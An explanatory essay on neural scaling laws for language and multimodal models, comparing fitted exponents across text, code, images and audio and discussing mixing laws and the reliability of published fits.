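# Scaling exponents that differ by data source, and scaling laws for mixtures of domains

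## What is a scaling law, and what would it mean for one law to describe a mixture?

In machine learning, a scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that predicts how well a model will perform from its size and the amount of data it trains on. To plan a large training run, developers of language models train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results, and use it to estimate how well a much larger and more expensive model should perform. The training data almost always mixes many sources (web pages, books, computer code, sometimes images and speech), and models improve faster on some sources than on others, so it is unclear in what sense one formula can describe a model that learns from all of them at once.

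### Tokens, loss and size

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are fragments of text averaging about four characters. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports 1.4 tokens per word in its collection of web text. Other kinds of data can also be turned into tokens. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (2023), Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues turned each image into 1,024 tokens and each second of speech into 50, and trained the same kind of model on images, speech, text, code and molecules.

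Given the tokens so far, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss on a single token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. The loss on a dataset is the average over all its tokens, and is called cross-entropy and measured in nats. At a loss of 2 nats, the model typically gives the right token a probability of e^−2, or about 14%. Lower loss is better, but it can't reach zero because nobody could predict every next token of a text with certainty.

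Two quantities describe the scale of a training run. N is the number of parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and D is the number of training tokens. Compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training, is roughly 6ND. Papers count N differently. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors, because the trend was cleaner without it. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) counts the embeddings. It also counts the parameters that sit idle for any given token in its mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. Model-size exponents from different papers are therefore not strictly comparable.

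### The formula

The early fits were pure power laws. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss fell as N^−0.076 when data was plentiful and as D^−0.095 when the model was large, so that doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted the form that has since become standard:

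L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

It is called the Chinchilla law, after a 70-billion-parameter model from the same study. Khandelwal and colleagues still started from it in late 2026, with a separate set of five numbers each for text, images and audio.

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, which Hoffmann and colleagues interpret as the inherent unpredictability of the text. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite number of tokens. Their sum is the excess loss, the part that more scale can remove. In each term, the coefficient (A or B) sets how large the term is at a given scale, and the exponent (α or β) sets how fast it shrinks as the scale grows.

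Doubling the data multiplies the data penalty by 2^−β. If β = 0.32, the factor is 0.80, so doubling removes about 20% of the penalty. If β = 0.11, the factor is 0.93, and doubling removes about 7%. Halving the penalty takes about nine times as much data when β = 0.32 and about 550 times as much when β = 0.11.

Aghajanyan and colleagues fitted these two values, the first to code and the second to images with captions. The values are good enough for the arithmetic, but the fit behind them should be treated with caution. With the coefficient printed for captioned images, the data penalty alone would be about 40 nats after 100 billion tokens, whereas guessing uniformly at random among the 65,536 vocabulary entries would give a loss of only 11.

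Doubling the coefficient B doubles the data penalty at every D, but each doubling of the data still removes the same fraction of the penalty. The ratio between two domains' penalties therefore stays constant as D grows if only their coefficients differ. If one domain has a smaller exponent, its penalty grows relative to the other's with every doubling of the data.

The floor is usually by far the largest of the three terms. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the law to data from the original study and obtained L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366. For a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens, the model-size penalty is 0.16 and the data penalty is 0.15, so the floor makes up 85% of the total loss of 2.13 nats.

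This affects how to read accuracy figures. Researchers usually score a scaling law by its mean relative error (MRE), the average gap between predicted and observed loss as a percentage of the observed loss. In the example, an MRE of 1% amounts to about 7% of the excess loss, which is the only part that anyone can still reduce.

The large floor also partly explains why the exponents from 2020 look so small beside those from 2022. Kaplan and colleagues measured the slope of the whole loss, including the floor. Measuring the refitted curve the same way, at the scale of the example, gives an exponent of about 0.03 for data, although β is 0.37. Exponents are comparable only between fits that treat the floor in the same way. The local exponent is the negative slope of the excess loss against scale at one point on log-log axes. It is useful when the excess loss does not follow an exact power law,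 but it also depends on which floor is subtracted.

How firmly do the data pin these numbers down? Less than one might hope, judging by the two fits of the Chinchilla law.

| | Floor E | α | β | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.34 | 0.28 | about 70 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.35 | 0.37 | about 20 |

Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the losses of 240 runs from the colours of a published chart, which adds some noise. The main cause of the gap, however, was that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, as the original team confirmed. Rounding added to the error, because the published β of 0.28 stood for 0.2849, and at 100 billion tokens the difference inflates the data penalty by about 13%. The refit's standard error for β is only 0.02, but for B it is 1,293 on an estimate of 2,085, since a steeper exponent with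 a larger coefficient can fit much the same points. Fitting alone could therefore explain an apparent difference of a few hundredths in β between two kinds of data.

The exponents also determine the compute-optimal split, the division of a fixed amount of compute C between model size and tokens that gives the lowest loss. Minimising L while holding C = 6ND constant gives a best model size that grows as C^(β/(α+β)). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the best number of tokens per parameter grows as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). This ratio stays nearly constant when α and β are close, hence the common advice to scale model size and tokens at the same rate.

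### Domains and mixture weights

A domain is a labelled source or kind of training data, such as code, Wikipedia, images or one language. The mixture weights, written h, are the shares of training tokens that come from each domain, and they add up to one. The corpus behind the Chinchilla law was a mixture. Its weights for the 70-billion-parameter model were 45% for a web collection called MassiveWeb, 30% for books, 10% each for news and for C4 (another web collection), 4% for code from GitHub and 1% for Wikipedia. That model was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the 4% share of code was 56 billion tokens.

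Training draws each example from domain i with probability h_i. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes static mixing, which keeps these probabilities fixed throughout a run, from dynamic mixing, which changes them during training. A formula that takes a single vector h as input assumes static mixing.

Researchers choose how to divide a corpus into domains, often by using the labels that come with the data. Aghajanyan and colleagues used a testable criterion instead. They treated two datasets as distinct when the perplexity (e raised to the loss) of a model trained on one was more than three times as high on the other as on its own, a threshold of about 1.1 nats in loss. A coarser or finer partition of the same corpus would yield different weights and curves.

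The target domain is the one on which researchers measure the loss, and it need not be part of the training mixture. A model has a separate loss on each domain, and weighting those losses by h gives the total loss on the mixture. Developers often want to weight the losses by what the model is for. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore has a second set of weights, w, for the importance of each domain, and the developer's task is to find the h that gives the lowest w-weighted loss. The best h need not equal w, partly because training on one domain can lower the loss on another (transfer) or raise it (interference).

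### Three claims that go by the name of a single law

People who ask whether a single law describes a mixture may be asking about one curve, one formula or one set of numbers. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others.

One law describes a mixture if a single power law fits the total loss on that mixture as N and D grow. The 2020 and 2022 fits were both of this kind, and each worked well over most of the range of its runs. It was not obvious that they would, since a sum of power laws with different exponents is not itself a power law. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the lowest loss attainable for a given amount of compute followed a slight curve on logarithmic axes instead of a straight line, so projections from very small models differed from projections from larger ones. They left the cause open, and the mixture is only one possibility.

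One formula means that the same expression fits every mixture, with the weights among its inputs. Such an expression is a mixing law. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, write the general case as

L(N, D, h) = E^h + A^h/N^(α^h) + B^h/D^(β^h)

where the superscript h marks a number that may depend on the weights. As it stands this is nearly empty, because it allows a fresh set of five numbers for each mixture. A mixing law has content only once it specifies how the five depend on h. It has to do so with few enough constants for small runs to determine, and still predict the loss on mixtures that nobody has trained on.

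The most demanding claim is that the same fitted constants would hold for other corpora and architectures without a new fit. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they did not know which of their results depended on the structure of natural language and which were universal. Hoffmann and colleagues partly tested this by repeating one of their analyses on C4 alone and on GitHub code alone. For a given compute budget C, they varied the model size to find the best one. The best size grew as C^0.50 on C4 and C^0.53 on code, compared with C^0.49 on the full mixture. They concluded that their results did not depend on the dataset, provided that training passed over the data no more than once.

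The check doesn't establish that conclusion, because the best model size depends on the ratio β/(α+β), and two domains can share that ratio while their exponents are far apart. In the fits by Aghajanyan and colleagues, α and β are 0.37 and 0.32 for code and 0.12 and 0.11 for captioned images, so one more doubling of scale is worth about three times as much on code. Yet the ratio is 0.46 for code and 0.48 for captioned images. Agreement on how to split the compute is therefore weak evidence that the losses fall at the same speed.

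A mixture may also have one smooth curve of its own even if no formula predicts the curve of the next mixture. A formula may have the right shape for every corpus, but its constants may still have to be refitted for each new one. Chen and colleagues list limited transfer across domains, models and validation sets among the open problems of data mixing.

### What a forecaster needs

Developers can typically afford to train their largest model only once, so they want to know its loss beforehand. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early public example. Shortly after the run began, OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss on an internal codebase that was not in the training data, using a curve fitted to models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute. Marin's *About Delphi* describes a more recent case, from a 2026 suite of open models. The team registered a forecast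 for a 25-billion-parameter run in advance, using 300 times less compute than the run itself, and came within 0.2% of the final loss. At the scale of the earlier example, that error would be between 1% and 2% of the excess loss, which is still small.

Marin's forecast needed only one curve because the small runs and the large one used the same mixture of web text, code and mathematical writing. A developer who wants to change the mixture as runs get larger needs a mixing law, and sometimes the change is hard to avoid because small domains run out of new text. The Chinchilla run went over Wikipedia 3.4 times even at a weight of 1%. Hoffmann and colleagues had cut that weight from the 2% used for an earlier model, Gopher, and said they adjusted the mixture because of the larger number of training tokens. A curve fitted to runs with 2% Wikipedia would describe a slightly different mixture from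 the one used to train Chinchilla.

If the exponents differ between domains, a single law can extrapolate poorly even when the mixture stays fixed, because the fast-improving domains make up a shrinking share of the excess loss as the run grows. The fit's error bars are a poor guide to this risk. In a simulation in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, standard 95% intervals contained the true values only 61% of the time at scales beyond the fitted range. Such intervals are reliable only if the formula has the right shape, which is in doubt for a mixture of domains.

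## How much do exponents differ between text, code, images and audio?

Researchers have measured scaling exponents for different kinds of data since 2017. They agree that the exponents differ but disagree about where loss falls fastest, and the two broadest studies give opposite answers for images. If the exponents were the same, mixing kinds of data would pose little difficulty, because the whole excess loss would shrink at one rate.

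### The first measurements

In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu trained networks for language modelling, translation, speech recognition and image classification. For each task, they took increasingly large subsets of a training set and searched for the best model size for each subset. On every task, the error fell as a power of the amount of data. The exponent was 0.066 for models that predict the next word, about 0.094 for models that predict the next character, 0.128 for translation, 0.299 for speech and 0.309 for images. Doubling the data therefore cut the word models' loss by about 4% and the image classifiers' error rate by about 19%.

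Architecture had almost no effect on the exponent. Word-level language models with two layers, four layers and a quite different internal structure all had the same exponent to within 1%. Two different designs for speech models also matched each other to within 1%. Hestness and colleagues concluded that a better architecture shifts the curve without changing its slope, and that the slope probably depends on the problem or the data.

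These exponents exaggerate the gap between language and images. Each task had its own error measure, and the same image classifiers had an exponent of 0.31 for the share of wrong first guesses, 0.35 for cross-entropy and 0.49 for the share of images whose label was missing from the top five guesses. The main fits also did not subtract the error that would remain with unlimited data. This flattens the language curves far more, because nobody can predict the next word with certainty, whereas a photograph usually has a clear label. The fitting method can change the exponent considerably. On the same translation data, curves for two fixed model sizes, fitted with a constant for the remaining error, had exponents of 0.30 and 0.36, while the curve through the best model at each data size, fitted without one, had an exponent of 0.13.

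Three years later, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI removed most of these differences in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020). They used one architecture and one loss, next-token cross-entropy, for images, video and mathematics problems, and subtracted a fitted floor from the loss. They mostly varied model size and compute, so their exponents give little information about the effect of data alone.

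| Data | Exponent for model size | Exponent for compute | Best model size grows as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8×8 pixels | 0.24 | 0.19 | C^0.64 |
| Images, 16×16 pixels | 0.22 | 0.16 | C^0.75 |
| Images, 32×32 pixels | 0.13 | 0.10 | C^0.65 |
| Images, 64×64 pixels as 256 codes | 0.13 | 0.11 | C^0.64 |
| Images, 64×64 pixels as 1,024 codes | 0.14 | 0.12 | C^0.70 |
| Video | 0.24 | 0.14 | C^0.71 |
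| Mathematics problems | 0.16 | 0.17 | C^0.69 |
| Text (no floor subtracted) | 0.07 | 0.05 | C^0.73 |

The text row is not comparable with the others because even the largest language models of the time did not yield a usable estimate of the loss floor.

An exponent for images is incomplete without the encoding that turned the pictures into tokens. All five image rows come from the same collection of web photographs. In the first three, the team shrank the pictures and turned each colour value of each pixel into a token. In the other two, a separate network compressed each picture into codes from a learned list. Going from 8×8 to 32×32 pixels nearly halved the model-size exponent. The exponent also depends on content. The team encoded each video frame with the network that produced the 256-code images, and the model-size exponent was 0.24 for video and 0.13 for still images.

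### Seven kinds of data in one set-up

Aghajanyan and colleagues ran the first broad comparison that varied model size and the amount of data together. For each kind of data, they trained models of seven sizes, from 8 million to 6.7 billion parameters, on 5, 10 and 100 billion tokens of that kind alone. They then fitted the five constants of the Chinchilla law to the 21 runs.

The two exponents combine into one that is easier to compare. The best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)), so at the compute-optimal split both penalties, and therefore the excess loss, shrink as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The fourth column below gives αβ/(α+β), which has the same meaning as the compute exponent of 2020.

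| Data | α | β | Exponent for compute | Formula's value for the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 1.7 |
| Molecules (chemical structures as text) | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 2.7 |
| Speech with transcripts | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 3.4 |
| Speech | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 3.6 |
| Text | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 18 |
| Images | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 53 |
| Images with captions | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 64 |

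By these fits, halving the excess loss takes about 57 times as much compute for code and about 43,000 times as much for images. Within this set-up, the differences are not noise. When the team retrained its speech and text models with ordinary left-to-right prediction instead of a variant that also fills in gaps, no exponent changed by more than 0.01.

The last column gives the loss that each published formula predicts at 6.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. For text, images and captioned images, the predicted loss is higher than the 11 nats of random guessing, which is a reason to doubt those fits. They also have the three smallest exponents, so the wide gap between code and images depends on the least believable fits.

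One possible explanation is that the formulas describe perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. As published, the fitting procedure of Aghajanyan and colleagues compares the logarithm of the formula with the loss, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues compared it with the logarithm of the loss. Taken literally, the formula then predicts perplexity. A perplexity of 18 for text corresponds to a loss of 2.9 nats, and 53 for images to 4.0, both plausible. The explanation is imperfect, because code has a fitted floor of 0.16 and perplexity can't fall below 1. If it is right, the 2023 exponents describe a different quantity from the others in this section, and the two kinds of exponent agree only when the loss is close to its floor.

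Several teams have fitted exponents for text, so their results can be compared. Aghajanyan and colleagues (2023) found an α of 0.18, about half the 0.34 that Hoffmann and colleagues found, although they described their text coefficients as similar to Hoffmann's. This difference between studies of text is nearly as large as the gap between text and code within the 2023 study.

### The reversal for vision

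In October 2026 Khandelwal and colleagues published exponents for text, vision and audio. They trained mixture-of-experts models of six sizes, from 457 million to 8.3 billion parameters. The runs on a single kind of data ranged from 10 to 100 billion tokens for text and from 5 to 25 billion for vision or audio. They fitted one formula to these runs and the runs on mixtures together, with interaction terms that are zero when there is only one kind of data.

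They compared their results with earlier fits. For text they used the Chinchilla law and a fit for mixture-of-experts models by Tian and colleagues, who found that the best model size grows as C^0.51. For vision they used results from *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025), and for audio, *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2026).

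| Fit | Data and model | α | β | Best model size grows as | Best token count grows as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Text, mixture-of-experts | 0.34 | 0.34 | C^0.50 | C^0.50 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Vision, mixture-of-experts | 0.50 | 0.51 | C^0.50 | C^0.50 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Audio, mixture-of-experts | 0.32 | 0.52 | C^0.62 | C^0.38 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Text, dense | 0.34 | 0.28 | C^0.46 | C^0.54 |
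| Shukor and colleagues | Images and text as input, text as output, dense | 0.30 | 0.34 | C^0.53 | C^0.47 |
| Manakul and colleagues | Audio, dense | – | – | C^0.37 | C^0.58 |

Vision was among the slowest kinds of data to improve with scale in the 2023 study, but it is the fastest in the 2026 study. Its compute exponent is now 0.25, so halving the excess loss takes about 16 times as much compute, compared with 43,000 times in the earlier fit. A general difference in method between the studies can't explain this, because the image α also rose relative to the text α, from about 0.7 times in 2023 to about 1.5 times in 2026.

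The earlier vision fit in the table does not help to decide between them. The models of Shukor and colleagues take images as input but produce only text, so their loss covers no image tokens. For that reason, the exponents hardly vary with the data on which the team measured the loss. On plain text, captions and documents with interleaved pictures, α lies between 0.30 and 0.31 and β is 0.34.

The image tokenizer is the most obvious of several things that changed between the 2023 and 2026 studies. Aghajanyan and colleagues (2023) used one with 8,192 codes and 1,024 tokens per picture, while Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) used the tokenizer of Emu3.5, an image-generating model, with about 131,000 codes. The 2020 experiments make it plausible that such a change moves the exponent a good deal. They don't show that it accounts for the whole difference, because the compute exponents for the five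 encodings ran from 0.10 to 0.19, and the 2023 and 2026 values lie outside that range on opposite sides.

One possible explanation for the higher vision exponents is the change from dense to mixture-of-experts models. Shukor and colleagues compared the two architectures on the same training mixture and found that using a mixture of experts raised α from 0.30 to 0.71, but raised the data exponent β only from 0.34 to 0.37. For vision, β rose from 0.13 or less to 0.51. The 2026 text models are also mixtures of experts, yet they have the ordinary α of 0.34, so the architecture would have to affect only vision.

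The images and the loss also changed. The 2023 study used 600 million filtered web images. The 2026 study used captioned images, with the caption before the image in half the examples and after it in the rest, and its vision loss includes the caption tokens. The captions probably explain little of the reversal. Adding them changed the 2023 exponents by at most 0.02, and the 2026 vision floor of 5.67 nats is three times the text floor, which suggests that image tokens make up most of the loss. Khandelwal and colleagues later separated the caption loss from the image loss, but they refitted only the coefficients, floors and interaction terms and kept one pair of exponents for both.

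The way the 2026 study counts parameters explains a small part of the gap between its α for vision and the 2023 value. The count includes the embedding table, which makes up 45% of the smallest model and 13% of the largest, so it narrows the range of model sizes. Without the table, every α in the study would be about 14% lower, but the one for vision would still be far above its 2023 value.

The 2026 exponent is also less certain than its two decimal places suggest. Khandelwal and colleagues report an α of 0.50 for vision in their main table, but 0.57 for the full fit in their appendix. When they fitted only the two smallest model sizes, they obtained 0.33, and adding one size at a time gave 1.10, 0.83 and 0.56. Wide ranges like this are common in such fits. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022) gives an image-classification example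 in which exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 matched one curve almost equally well.

The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because each measured a different combination of tokenizer, image dataset, loss and architecture. Nobody has varied these one at a time to explain the difference in results. I would rank the tokenizer and the flawed 2023 fits above the architecture and the captions as causes, but the evidence for this ranking is weak.

 

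A forecaster who needs an exponent for image data has to measure it with the same tokenizer and images that the large run will use.

The task can change the exponent even when the kind of data stays the same. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, trained classifiers on one kind of input at a time. With images alone, the data exponent was 0.68 for recognising handwritten digits and 0.10 for answering questions about photographs, where most of the information is in the question's text. The two tasks also used different models, and classification is not next-token prediction, but a sevenfold difference between two image tasks is hard to reconcile with a fixed exponent for each kind of data.

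### What the exponents imply for spending compute

The compute-optimal split between parameters and tokens depends only on the ratio of α to β, and audio in the 2026 fit is the clearest case of an uneven split. Its β of 0.52 means the data penalty shrinks quickly as tokens are added, while its α of 0.32 means the model-size penalty shrinks slowly as parameters are added. More of each increase in compute therefore has to go into parameters to keep the two penalties shrinking at the same rate. With ten times the compute, the model should be 4.2 times as large and train on 2.4 times as many tokens. For text and vision, where α and β are nearly equal, both should grow about 3.2 times.

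The best model size thus grows with compute at a similar rate for vision and text, although vision improves much faster. Experiments in 2020 had already shown this pattern. The best model size grew as C^0.64 to C^0.75, where C is compute, on every kind of data, while the exponents for loss against model size ranged from 0.13 to 0.24 among the fits with a floor. Henighan and colleagues called the growth of the best model size nearly universal, with an exponent of about 0.7. Later fits for text put that exponent near 0.5, and audio now looks like an exception too.

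Studies disagree on which way audio departs from the rule. Manakul and colleagues trained 64 dense models of 77 million to 4.2 billion parameters on a mixture of 95% speech and 5% text, varying the model size at each of seven compute budgets to find the lowest loss. The best model size grew as C^0.37 and the best token count as C^0.58. The two exponents should add up to one because compute is proportional to model size times tokens, so the shortfall of 0.05 gives a rough idea of the error. Even so, the best token count grew faster than the best model size, the reverse of the 2026 mixture-of-experts fit by Khandelwal and colleagues. For a hundredfold increase in compute, Manakul and colleagues would enlarge the model about 5 times and Khandelwal and colleagues about 17 times.

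Khandelwal and colleagues suggest two reasons for the disagreement: their mixture-of-experts architecture and the greater amount of information in each of their audio tokens. However, the only direct comparison of architectures found the opposite effect. When Shukor and colleagues moved from dense models to mixtures of experts, the best model size grew as C^0.36 instead of C^0.53, which favours tokens over parameters. Refitting the 2026 data on only the four or the five smallest model sizes also gives C^0.62 for audio, but refitting on the three smallest gives C^0.37.

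The amount of information per token is a better-supported explanation. Manakul and colleagues turned each second of sound into 100 tokens, which record the voice and its acoustic detail as well as the words. They argue that tokens carrying so little information call for more data, though they say their small compute budgets may have exaggerated the effect. Aghajanyan and colleagues used 50 tokens per second, and their speech exponents imply a best model size growing as C^0.44. Khandelwal and colleagues used 40 tokens per second and found C^0.62. The three results follow the order of the token rates, but they come from different set-ups, and Manakul and colleagues leave varying the token rate within one set-up to future work.

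## Do text corpora differ in exponent, or only in coefficient and floor?

As far as anyone can measure, text corpora differ mostly in coefficient and floor. Exponents for images, audio and text may differ widely, but when one team trains every model the same way, text corpora as different as code and web pages have exponents within about 13% of each other. The fits have errors of roughly that size, so it is unclear whether the difference is real.

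### Turning one corpus's law into another's

The strongest evidence comes from *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained 528 language models, 88 on each of six corpora: web pages (FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu), broad mixtures (SlimPajama and SmolLM Corpus), mathematical material (ProofPile 2) and code (StarCoder). The models had between 20 million and 1.7 billion parameters and shared one architecture, tokenizer and learning-rate schedule. They also trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on each corpus with 20 times the compute of the largest run in the fits, and used these six models only to test the extrapolation.

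To compare two corpora, they paired each model trained on corpus 0 with the model of the same size N trained on the same number of tokens D from corpus 1. One curve described the pairs:

L₁ − E₁ = K (L₀ − E₀)^κ

E₀ and E₁ are the floors, so the equation relates the two excess losses. K is the excess loss on corpus 1 at the scale where the excess loss on corpus 0 is 1 nat. κ compares how fast the two excess losses shrink as scale increases. If κ = 1, they shrink by the same fraction, and if κ = 2, halving the excess loss on corpus 0 quarters the excess loss on corpus 1.

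To get from κ to the exponents, one needs a formula for the loss on each corpus. Brandfonbrener and colleagues used an older form by Kaplan and colleagues and added a floor:

L = E + [(A/N)^(α/β) + B/D]^β

The excess loss is (A/N)^α with unlimited data and (B/D)^β with a model of unlimited size, so α and β play the same roles as in the Chinchilla law. A is now a number of parameters and B a number of tokens. A model with A parameters and unlimited data would have an excess loss of 1 nat.

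Substituting this law for corpus 0 into the relation gives

L₁ − E₁ = K [(A₀/N)^(α₀/β₀) + B₀/D]^(κβ₀)

This has the form of a scaling law for corpus 1, so matching terms gives its constants. The power outside the brackets must be β₁, so β₁ = κβ₀. The power inside the brackets is still α₀/β₀ and must equal α₁/β₁, so α₁ = κα₀. Moving K inside the brackets multiplies both terms by K^(1/(κβ₀)), so B₁ = K^(1/(κβ₀)) B₀ and A₁ = K^(1/(κα₀)) A₀. Thus κ multiplies both exponents, and K changes only the coefficients. The same substitution fails for the Chinchilla law, because raising a sum of two power terms to the power κ does not give another such sum unless κ = 1.

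The table gives the constants the team fitted to each corpus separately, along with κ and K for the step from FineWeb-Edu to that corpus.

| Corpus | Floor E | α | β | κ | K | α, Chinchilla law | β, Chinchilla law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 2.17 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.97 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| SlimPajama | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.97 | 1.05 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
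| SmolLM Corpus | 1.53 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| ProofPile 2 | 1.32 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 1.07 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| StarCoder | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 1.10 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.44 |

Over all pairs of corpora, κ ranged only from 0.88 to 1.13, and both extremes came from pairing StarCoder with SlimPajama. K ranged from 0.55 to 1.72, and the floor for web text is 2.5 times the floor for code.

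K and κ are not quite comparable, because K describes the gap at one scale. When the excess loss on FineWeb-Edu is 1 nat, the excess loss on code is 63% as large. When the excess loss on FineWeb-Edu is 0.25 nats, roughly what the fitted law predicts for the 3.3-billion-parameter model, the excess loss on code is 55% as large. Going from 1 nat to 0.25 nats takes about 600 times as much compute. Most of the gap between the two corpora is therefore already present at small scale, and the difference in exponents widens it slowly.

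The tokenizer affects the coefficient K and the floors more directly than the exponent κ. Loss is averaged per token, and a tokenizer may split code and prose into tokens of different average lengths. If a new tokenizer only multiplied every loss on code by a constant, K and the floor for code would be multiplied by the same constant and κ would not change. Part of the gap in K between code and prose may therefore come from the tokenizer.

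The relation also implies that every corpus has the same compute-optimal model size. Whatever the exact formula, L₁ rises whenever L₀ rises for a fixed compute budget, so the model size with the lowest loss on one corpus also has the lowest loss on the other. The separate fits roughly agree. The best model size grew as C^0.50 to C^0.52 across the six corpora, or as C^0.45 to C^0.50 with the Chinchilla law. Under the Chinchilla fits, the best model becomes 8 to 10 times as large when compute increases a hundredfold. Brandfonbrener and colleagues caution that the result may fail for other pairs of corpora and would not hold if the architecture or training algorithm changed between the two.

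With this relation, a new corpus needs few runs of its own. Given 88 runs on one corpus and 8 on another, translating the first corpus's law to the second explained 98.6% to 99.1% of the variance in the losses of all 88 models on the second corpus. A law fitted to the 8 runs alone explained 45% to 97.5%.

The results above are for models measured on the kind of text they trained on. When models trained on FineWeb-Edu were measured on other targets, κ varied far more: 1.08 for HellaSwag (a sentence-completion test), 0.53 for science and mathematics exam questions, and 0.36 for easy school science questions. These fits are noisier, but they suggest that the exponent depends more on the target domain than on the training corpus.

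### Does text that is harder to compress call for more tokens?

Pandey (2024), in *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about the compute-optimal split. Pandey measured a dataset's complexity by its size after compression with gzip, a common file compressor, divided by its original size. The data came from six artificial grammars, sets of random rules that expand symbols into sequences of tokens. The simplest had 3 grammatical categories and 20 tokens, and the most complex had 100 categories and 2,000 tokens. Pandey trained models of six sizes, from 4 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on six amounts of data, from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, and fitted the Chinchilla law to each dataset.

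As the compression ratio rose from 0.12 to 0.60, α fell from 1.05 to 0.56 and β fell from 1.31 to 0.14. Because β fell faster, the best model size grew with compute C as C^0.55 for the most compressible data and as C^0.20 for the least compressible. With ten times the compute, the best model would be 3.6 times as large and trained on 2.8 times the tokens for the most compressible data, compared with 1.6 times and 6.3 times for the least compressible. Code compresses better than ordinary prose, so by this rule more of any extra compute should go into parameters. Pandey estimated that following the rule would match the performance of the code model StarCoder with 24% less compute.

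Two checks support the link between compressibility and exponents within the artificial data. The exponents still shifted when Pandey kept the vocabulary fixed at 300 tokens, and they barely changed between grammars that differed in structure but compressed about equally well.

The size of the effect is much less secure. Four of the five printed floors are negative, which is impossible for a cross-entropy, and one is −1,693. The numbers make sense if the table lists the natural logarithms of E, A and B, but the floors would then be 0.48, 0.77, 0.24, 0 and 3.2 nats, with no steady trend as the grammars get harder. Fits with floors this erratic can't give reliable exponents. The runs were also very short. Even with 100 million tokens, the largest model was trained on one token for every 14 parameters, whereas the compute-optimal ratio for web text is about 20 tokens per parameter. Pandey's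 linear rule for β also reaches zero at a compression ratio of 0.66, beyond which more data would not help.

Real code does not follow the prediction either. In the Chinchilla-law fits by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the best model size grows as C^0.45 for code and C^0.50 for web text, so slightly more of any added compute goes to tokens for code than for web text. In the formula they propose themselves, the two exponents are nearly equal. Pandey lists the restriction to artificial data as a limitation, and his result is best treated as a hypothesis about grammars.

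### How a fit trades the floor against the exponent

Suppose a team trains on 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 billion tokens, using models large enough that the model-size penalty is negligible. The table compares two scaling laws for the results, with D in billions of tokens.

| Tokens | L = 1.80 + 1.00/D^0.30 | L = 1.97 + 0.84/D^0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.800 | 2.810 |
| 2 billion | 2.612 | 2.607 |
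| 4 billion | 2.460 | 2.452 |
| 8 billion | 2.336 | 2.336 |
| 16 billion | 2.235 | 2.247 |
| 1,000 billion | 1.926 | 2.023 |

Over the five runs, the two laws differ by at most 0.012 nats, and by 0.3% of the loss on average, even though one exponent is a third larger than the other. A lower floor leaves more excess loss at every point, so a smaller exponent can fit nearly the same losses. At a trillion tokens, the two predictions differ by 5%.

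Training noise alone can hide a gap of 0.012 nats. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) found a median spread of 0.027 nats between runs with the same settings in a public set of models trained on web text. To separate the two laws in the example, the team would need the much longer runs it was hoping to avoid.

Published fits have the same problem. *Skaling* (2026) attributes the difficulty of estimating the floor to the other constants, which can shift to offset any error in it. In a particle physics example from *Predict before you train* (2026), the floor could lie anywhere from 0 to about 0.2 with a negligible change in the quality of the fit. The data exponent appeared precise to within 0.003 when the floor was fixed at zero, but could be as high as 0.09 when the floor was allowed to vary.

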